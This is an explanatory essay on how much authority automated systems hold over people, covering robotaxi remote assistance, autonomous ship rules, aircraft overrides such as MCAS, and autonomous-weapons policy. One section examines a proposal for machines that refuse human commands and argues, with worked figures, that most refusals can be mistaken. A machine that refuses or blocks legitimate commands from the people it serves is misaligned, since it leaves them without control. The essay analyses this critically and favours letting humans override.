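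A backlog of requests for help can quickly stop a fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 agents, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help about once every 100 minutes, so the agents receive about 10 requests a minute and answer almost immediately.

In a blackout, each car sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving and waits for the answer. At first, that makes 200 requests a minute. The queue grows, but waiting cars send no new requests, so it eventually settles. By then, the agents answer 40 cars a minute, and each car goes through a cycle of 5 minutes' driving and a delay of D minutes:

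1,000 = 40 × (5 + D)

D = 1,000/40 − 5 = 20 minutes

Each car drives for 5 minutes in every 25, so about 200 are moving at any moment and 800 are standing still. If the requests come at random, about 500 cars will have stopped within 5 minutes and about 700 within 10. A manager who took 55 minutes to suspend the service would be far too late.

| Change | Average delay | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
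| None | 20 minutes | 800 of 1,000 |
| Cars send requests every 10 minutes of driving | 15 minutes | 600 of 1,000 |
| 40 agents instead of 20 | 7.5 minutes | 600 of 1,000 |
| 500 cars on the road instead of 1,000 | 7.5 minutes | 300 of 500 |

Doubling the staff still leaves most of the fleet stationary. To cut the delay to the 30 seconds an answer takes, the company would need at least 91 agents or a fleet of no more than 220 cars. It could also change the software so that the cars send requests only about every 25 minutes. This is the most practical remedy because it needs no extra staff and keeps every car in service.

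Sorting the requests by urgency would change which cars wait, without shortening the average delay. An agent should help a car outside a fire station before one in a quiet side street. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request may not help until the car in front has moved.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which makes cars there more likely to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without requesting confirmation. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also told the city that it had introduced a way to rank urgent problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training.

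These changes address the cause Waymo described. They would help less in an earthquake that damaged the mobile network, because staff would need a connection to tell the cars about the blackout. The cars therefore also need a limit on how long they wait for an answer. After a minute, for example, a car could cross carefully if the junction is clear, or else pull over.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the California regulator that the blackout had raised no safety issue that needed addressing in the rulemaking then under way. That claim is hard to accept after a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or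 its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide figures for staff and cars two weeks earlier.

### The autonomous ship code

Delay is a smaller problem for a ship. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and a ship at 15 knots moves only 2 metres in that time. Losing the link is more serious, because the ship travels 4.6 kilometres in 10 minutes, and stopping would leave it adrift.

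The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if a crew is on board to do other work. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it applies to ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, but the IMO invites governments to use it for smaller ships too. The code excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and state-owned ships on non-commercial government service.

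The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments can choose whether to apply it. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, it plans to gather evidence from ships that use the voluntary code.

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. Under the code, a centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If it takes on a second ship, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. This precaution is useful because a team that can manage one ship may not be able to manage emergencies on two at once. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, plus training in remote work. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and both the centre and the ship must show which location has control.

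### The master ashore

Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work from a remote centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. A new master must have time to understand the situation before taking over. The code's one-master rule doesn't limit how many ships a master can be in charge of, so national authorities have to control the workload through the staffing documents they issue for each ship.

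The crew or remote operators must be able to understand what the system is doing, supervise it and intervene. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

None of this helps a master whose link to the ship has failed, so the code calls for connections that survive any single failure and for predefined fallback states. The ship's anchor should work by remote or automatic command in an emergency. But the code sets no maximum delay or outage, so each shipowner has to propose limits and persuade the authorities to accept them. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) records the view that the code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity and that network capacity should be analysed.

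One delegation also objected that nobody yet had enough experience with remote centres to decide whether one could count as part of a ship's bridge. The final text still lets national authorities treat a remote centre as part of the bridge, so that existing watchkeeping rules can apply to staff ashore. IMO left detailed training guidance for later.

### Is a supervised ship autonomous?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the international law scholar Friedman (2026) doubts that the definitions in a late draft of the code are consistent. The draft defines autonomous equipment as able to determine its actions without human intervention, yet requires human oversight of every ship. She therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

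The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a system can work without intervention while a person remains able to intervene. The final definition also applies only "under specified conditions". But the code expects the crew or remote operators to be able and ready to take over at all times. This resembles level 3 driving automation more than level 4, and it largely rules out ships that nobody is watching.

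Friedman also finds it unclear whether "remote operation" needs a person, or whether a computer ashore could run the ship. The final text only partly settles this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, but defines remote operation only as operating functions from outside the ship. It also allows software as well as people to perform or supervise control actions. A company could therefore try to argue that a computer ashore was supervising the computer on board. The human master would still be responsible for the ship, but might have no better view of it than the agent in Michigan had of the school bus.

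## When should a human command override the machine?

An override is a command from either the human or the machine that replaces or stops what the other is doing. The code for autonomous ships gives final authority to a human master. Designers have sometimes given it to the machine instead, because people make fatal mistakes too.

### Who gets the last word?

Designers can let human commands always override the machine. The EU's new Machinery Regulation tends toward this approach for driverless machines such as farm robots. A supervisor can stop the robot, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry. This works well if the supervisor can see the danger and stopping is safe.

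Designers can also set a fixed limit that the machine always enforces, whatever the human commands. A speed limiter holds a lorry to its maximum speed however hard the driver presses the accelerator. When their flight computers are working normally, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners do not let a pilot raise the nose far enough to stall. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, a pilot who pulls the control column hard enough can go past the limit.

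Authority can also depend on the situation. A car might hand over the steering at once on an empty road, but not halfway through a lane change. This approach suits more cases than a fixed rule, but the driver may not know whether they or the car has control. The same problem, called mode confusion, affects users of driver assistance.

Whether a human command should override the machine depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong, how much time there is, and which mistake would do more harm. Stopping a factory machine is an easy case because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm.

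### How an emergency stop works

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machinery (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action, such as pressing a button, trigger the stop. The function must always be available and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine. A similar rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi from setting off again with a woman underneath, although software rather than a person had stopped the car.

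Under the standard, stopping the machine must not create new hazards, and the person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences first. In effect, the designer decides how the machine stops, so the person only has to decide whether to stop it. The standard also forbids using the button in place of guards and other safeguards.

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on electrical equipment.

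| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | A saw |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A fast robot arm |
| 2 | Stays on during the stop and afterwards | A machine pausing between tasks |

According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after a risk assessment.

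Cutting the power suits a saw because the saw stays in place and its blade can only hurt someone within reach. Friction or a spring-loaded brake then stops the blade. A moving car still needs power to steer and brake, so its emergency stop has to resemble a category 1 stop. ABB's IRC5 robot controller has a similar automatic stop, which by default uses the motors to brake the arm for about a second before cutting the power, according to its *Product manual*.

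Some power may have to stay on after the machine has stopped. In a guide to its machinery rules, the European Commission gives the example of parts that would fall without power. A stopped car likewise needs power for its hazard lights and its link to remote staff. It also needs a parking brake that holds on a hill without power.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to decide who prevails while it keeps flying.

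### How MCAS fought its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

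Two aircraft crashed after that sensor gave false readings, in a similar sequence:

1. The sensor indicated that the angle of attack was dangerously high.
2. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds.
3. The pilots pressed switches on their control wheels to tilt it back, which interrupted MCAS.
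4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again because the reading was still high.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard.

In October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air flight countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised by then, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at high speed. After the crew restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

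Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem quickly. US guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, Courthouse News reports. But one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to CBS News. MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in 10.

Pilots also knew too little about the system. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had rejected an MCAS indicator light. The committee accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots, as quoted in KSL's *US House report*. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor. Pilots could therefore cancel MCAS, but they had to work out, with several alarms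 sounding, that they needed to.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It now compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required new training and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but that is acceptable here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

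### How Auto GCAS takes over

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes control from the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from a hard turn. Its developers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid the ground.

The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. The pilot keeps control until that path no longer clears the ground by a margin. The system then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

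A simplified calculation shows how late this can be. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s, so it loses about 177 metres of height every second. If it pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g, the radius of its path is

250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

and it loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 metres, before it levels out. Rolling upright for a second first costs another 177 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the system has to act at about 700 metres, 4 seconds before impact. Most pilots who intend to pull up would already have done so, which is why the system rarely gets in their way.

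Markers on the pilot's display move closer together as the manoeuvre approaches. The pilot can cancel it with a switch on the control stick. Otherwise it happens automatically, even if the pilot is unconscious.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one of the clearest cases, recorded on cockpit video in 2016, a student passed out during a training fight over Arizona. His aircraft dived while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled it up. In other cases the pilot might have recovered unaided, so the count of lives saved involves some judgement. The count also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent.

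### What separates the two systems

| | MCAS as first designed | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One angle-of-attack sensor | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks that disable the system if the data are unreliable |
| Timing | Whenever the sensor reading was too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off | Only when the pilot has almost run out of time |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time, with no limit on repeats | One roll and pull-up, then control returns to the pilot |
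| Visibility | No indicator light, and no mention in most pilots' training | Markers on the display, and pilots know how it works |
| Cancel | A switch that worked for 5 seconds, or cutting power to the stabiliser motor | A switch on the stick |

The main limit on Auto GCAS's authority is how long it can act. Its pull-up is violent, at several times the force of gravity, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser slowly but could keep doing so until the pilots lost control.

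The comparison slightly favors Auto GCAS, because terrain rarely moves and an aircraft heading for a mountain almost always needs to turn away. A car has no map of where pedestrians will be, so its designers will find it harder to know when the human is wrong.

### When a driver takes the wheel back

An automated car with a steering wheel has to distinguish a deliberate turn of the wheel from an accidental bump by a knee. If it hands over control too readily, a sleeping driver who slumps forward could switch the system off. If it needs too much force, an alert driver may not be able to steer round an obstacle in time.

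UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered level 3 lane-keeping systems since 2021, sets conditions for when a driver's input overrides the system. Steering overrides it once the input passes a threshold of force and duration, and that threshold has to take account of whether the driver is paying attention. Braking harder than the system also overrides it. If a car travelling at 67 mph waits 0.2 seconds to confirm that the driver's steering is deliberate, it covers 6 metres before the override takes effect.

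The regulation also lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input when it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, for example if a driver wakes suddenly and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane. Under SAE International's levels, a level 3 system should switch off immediately when the user asks, but a level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has finished a lane change.

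Suppressing a driver's command is dangerous when the driver has seen a hazard that the sensors missed. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a fallen tree that the car has failed to detect. The system correctly detects another car in the next lane and blocks the swerve, so the car hits the tree at full speed. Designers could reduce this risk by never suppressing the driver's braking, limiting steering resistance to about a second, and letting drivers override that resistance if they keep turning the wheel.

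This question also came up during the drafting of the 2026 UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to amend the May 2025 draft's provision on suppressing controls, and another on the state of the vehicle's controls.

### A car without a wheel or pedals

Robotaxi passengers can usually press a button to make the car pull over, but the car chooses where. Letting the car choose is reasonable when a passenger feels ill, but the button does not help a passenger who notices a child the software has missed, because a car at 20 mph travels about 18 metres while the passenger spends two seconds finding the button on a screen.

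A physical button that applied the brakes at once would be faster, but the passenger might press it while the car is on a railway crossing. Under the principle in ISO 13850, a frightened passenger should not have to think about where the car will stop, so the car should brake and then clear the rails by itself.

Tesla's Cybercab, which went into service in Austin in September 2026, has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A few days after the launch, two riders found a joystick on the touchscreen, with buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Neither could move the car with the joystick, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Emergency crews can use it after calling Tesla support and showing identification to a camera on the car.

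*Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) reports an Austin fire captain's concern that gloves, sweat, dirt or damage to the car could make the Cybercab's touchscreen useless. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars.

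Their complaint is reasonable because a crash that leaves the car blocking an ambulance can also break its screen, camera or power supply, and a large emergency can make Tesla's staff unreachable. A steering wheel would help only if crews could also switch off the automated driving. Crews also need a mechanical way to release the brakes and push or tow the car without anyone's permission.

### The Cybercab inquiry

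NHTSA is investigating whether the Cybercab was legal to put on the road. Under the American system of self-certification, Tesla declared that the car meets every applicable federal standard. One of those standards, FMVSS 135, requires "a foot control" for the service brakes.

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car like the Cybercab.

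A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). The agency asked, among other things, whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted pedals for the tests and then removed them, the results would be for a different car from the one in service.

Tesla asked NHTSA for eight more weeks to respond on Cybercab safety, and the agency moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. The company answered, but marked its entire response confidential. The only substantial public part is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's chief counsel can still require a public version. As of early November, the agency had not found that the Cybercab violates any standard.

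A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has obtained one, but Tesla has not. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, maintains that the limit does not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the car does not comply under any reasonable reading of the standards. The wording on foot brakes supports Brooks, unless Tesla can show that the requirement does not apply to a car with no driver.

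NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the agency has begun eight rulemakings over the past year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. On 26 June 2026 it proposed changing the brake standard for automated vehicles. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the change is unlikely to take effect before 2028. The existing requirement applies until then.

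Meanwhile, Tesla is expanding the fleet. Texas had 773 registered Cybercabs by 17 November, though not all necessarily carry riders, and Tesla aims to deliver some to private owners in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

The brake pedal requirement guarantees that a person can stop the car, and a company that removes the pedal should have to show what replaces it. The inquiry will not settle whether the Cybercab drives safely, because passengers might never use a pedal and a car without one could still have an excellent crash record.

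### Should a machine ever refuse?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always obeys can be unsafe. One of its examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross the road on a green light while a driver is running the red. The robot should refuse because obeying would injure its owner.

Under one proposal, a machine would check whether a command is feasible, safe, permissible and efficient. It would have to give reasons for refusing, and the user could override some refusals after accepting liability.

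| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would damage the machine or is inefficient | In an emergency |

Treating users and bystanders differently is sensible, because a person can accept a risk for themselves but not for a stranger. However, the guide dog case does not fit this distinction very well. The table lets users accept danger to themselves, but elsewhere in the paper Slavkovik and colleagues include the guide dog among the cases in which the human should have no choice.

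The categories also overlap. In another example, a passenger who needs a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, and eventually forces it to. The table allows this if the only problem is the law, but not if a cyclist is coming. The taxi's own perception determines which rule applies, so a taxi that mistakes a shadow for a cyclist would refuse, and the passenger could not override it.

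Slavkovik and colleagues want overrides because machines are sometimes wrong. But their table rules out an override when the machine detects a danger to others, even though mistakenly refusing a command could also kill people in that situation. MCAS, for example, responded to a false sign of danger to everyone aboard, and a rule against overriding it would have taken away the pilots' only defence.

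The share of a machine's refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose people give a machine a million commands, of which 100 are dangerous. It refuses 99 of those, but also refuses one in every 1,000 safe commands, which makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals. About 10 in 11 of its refusals are then wrong, even though it judges about 99.9% of all commands correctly.

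Those refusals may still be worthwhile if a mistake only makes a taxi wait. But if one in five of the blocked commands was an attempt to avoid a crash, the machine would cause about 200 crashes to prevent 99 dangerous actions. If people could cancel refusals, and cancelled all the mistaken ones and half of the correct ones, about 50 more dangerous commands would get through, but no safe command would stay blocked. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is usually worth letting people cancel a refusal, even if they sometimes misuse that ability.

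Letting an operator override the machine does not protect against an operator who intends harm. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A ground-avoidance system that he could not switch off might have saved them. But with a faulty map or position, the same system could force a healthy aircraft away from a runway, so its designers would need much better evidence that it was right than Boeing had for MCAS. They could also require a second person to approve the override, though there may not be time for that in an emergency.

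Designers can give a machine more freedom to refuse a command to go than a command to stop. A robotaxi that refuses to drive past a school bus stays where it is, so staff can review the decision, whereas one that refuses to stop may hit someone before anybody can intervene. Even so, if a car refuses to leave a railway crossing, someone needs a way to move it before a train arrives.

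## What controls apply to autonomous weapons?

Safety for a weapon means no unintended engagement. The weapon does not go off by accident or attack anything its commander did not mean to attack. Safety cannot mean that nobody gets hurt, because an air-defence battery that does not fire may let a missile hit the people it protects.

Holding fire is also a less safe fallback than parking a car, because it can leave the defenders exposed. In September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon against hostile drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo also stops the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but a mistake in the original review will affect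 everyone who relies on it.

An autonomous weapon also faces an enemy who wants it to fail. If it misidentifies one target in 10,000 during trials, it may do much worse in war once the enemy has learned how to fool it.

### Vehicle, warhead and decision

An armed uncrewed vehicle can kill the wrong person in several ways, which need different safeguards.

| What has to be safe | Example of a failure | Main safeguards |
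|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | It runs over a soldier from its own side | Reliable brakes, fallback and run-time assurance, as in a civilian vehicle |
| The arming of the weapon | A warhead goes off while a crew is loading it | Interlocks, and arming as late as possible |
| The decision to use force | A missile in perfect working order hits a friendly aircraft | Identification of the target, human judgment and rules on when to fire |

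An interlock blocks an action until some condition is met. Several independent interlocks make an accidental firing very unlikely, but they also make the weapon more likely to fail when somebody needs it. Suppose each of three such interlocks wrongly allows firing once in 1,000 times and wrongly blocks it once in 100. All three would wrongly allow firing only once in a billion times, but at least one would block a necessary shot about 3% of the time. That hardly matters on a training range, but for a ship under attack it could mean that three missiles in every hundred get through.

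Interlocks and good brakes do not protect against a weapon that correctly carries out a mistaken decision, and most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about that decision.

### The 2021 safety precepts

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 precepts for uncrewed military systems. Nine are for programme managers, 12 cover operation and 15 cover design. The precepts are recommendations, and a programme can depart from one if it records its engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk agrees.

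The guide's safety analysis depends on states and modes. A state is the system's condition, such as "weapons armed", while a mode is what the system is being used for, such as transport or maintenance. The same state can be safe in one mode and unsafe in another. An armed weapon is unsafe during transport, but the guide counts it as safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". Engineers therefore have to identify dangerous combinations of state and mode and prevent the system from entering them. Crews should treat the system as unsafe until they can verify its state.

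Machine learning makes this harder because a system that keeps learning may create states that nobody analysed. The precepts call for an operator to be able to switch learning off and for engineers to validate any new behaviour before it can affect safety.

At a deterministic checkpoint, an operator or a simple piece of software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can stop it. "Deterministic" means that the same input always produces the same answer. For example, a checkpoint could reject any plan that takes the vehicle outside a permitted area or continues past a time limit. A checkpoint is a form of run-time assurance and has the same weakness. It can confirm that a target is inside the permitted area, but if it relies on the weapon's own identification, it will approve a misidentified target.

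Under the precepts on control, only a human can command, but the "control entity" that carries out the command may be a human or software. A system should obey valid commands only from its authorised controller, and an operator should keep active control while handing over to another. Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the control entity's consent under criteria that an operator has set or checked. Software can therefore give the final consent. Another precept lets autonomous functions engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance, although that definition can be broad.

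Operators should also be able to take over or abort the mission, but only where this is "appropriate and feasible". It may not be feasible if communications are lost, which the guide lists as a possible cause of an accident. The guide calls for a preconfigured safe state after a safety-critical failure, and for operators to be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

The 1907 rules for torpedoes and mines suggest that a munition should become harmless when it loses its link. But an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming it. Partly for this reason, armed forces want autonomous weapons that can continue without a link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that such weapons could operate where communications are poor or blocked.

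### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if somebody is watching and could stop it.

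A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* includes some guided missiles in this category, because a person chooses the target even though the missile guides itself to it. American policy bans neither semi-autonomous nor autonomous weapons.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon in accordance with the law of war and the safety rules. The weapon can then operate autonomously, as the directive does not require manual control or a human in the loop. This flexibility is useful because an interceptor over an empty sea needs less supervision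 than a loitering munition over a town. But the directive sets no minimum for how much the person must know about the targets or how recently they must have checked.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This contradicts the Congressional Research Service's reading, at least if "in the loop" means approving each strike. The 2021 guide uses the phrase more loosely to include a person who approves a set of targets in advance, so the human in the loop might never see the target the weapon hits.

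The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must be able to stop an engagement, or request more human input, if it cannot proceed as its commander and operator intended. It must be robust against failures that would cause unintended engagements or let somebody else take control. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it, unless the weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary can waive either review for "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. A legislative provision described by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days.

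Outsiders cannot judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. The exemptions also cover supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attack, if the weapons target objects such as missiles instead of people. Patriot, the air-defence system behind the best-documented accidents, is roughly this kind of weapon.

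### Has the Pentagon replaced the directive?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had announced no new version by late November 2026. The January 2023 text therefore still appears to apply, although the department could have finished a revision without releasing it.

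The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for its use. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Waymo can withdraw its whole fleet from service when something goes wrong, but a military supplier should have no such power. This protects soldiers from losing a system during a battle, and it means that only the armed forces can stop one that misbehaves.

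The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the revised principles, the Pentagon foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

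Some in Congress want firmer limits. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but is less specific, and in July neither was certain to become law.

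Stricter rules would help only if programmes followed them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But if nobody monitors a weapon in service, its developers may not learn that it was approved on a false assumption.

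### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

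The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were based on types from all over the world, and the investigators thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not to identify false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, which limited their picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its pilots. The crew followed their rules for self-defence, but if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

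Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, describes a false missile track and an order to make the launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given a separate order to fire.

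In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon reported on Patriot's performance. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

### Does a veto amount to control?

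The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, and they had a minute to decide, which is more than most drivers get and over 20 times the average takeover time in the driving experiments. But they could not tell that the computer was wrong, because they received no transponder signal, lacked the wider radar picture, and had not been trained to suspect a false alarm. In Scharre's account of the F/A-18 loss, the operators could have kept the launchers on standby, but they did not realise that making them ready would amount to a decision to fire. Drivers experience similar confusion about which mode a system is in.

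An operator's veto is of little use without information independent of the system, and the problem is worse when real threats are rare. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the war and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who approved every alarm would fire at about four friendly aircraft, while refusing every alarm would let all nine missiles through. More time without more information would not improve either result.

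John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the losses, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Crews can therefore have the formal power to refuse but little control.

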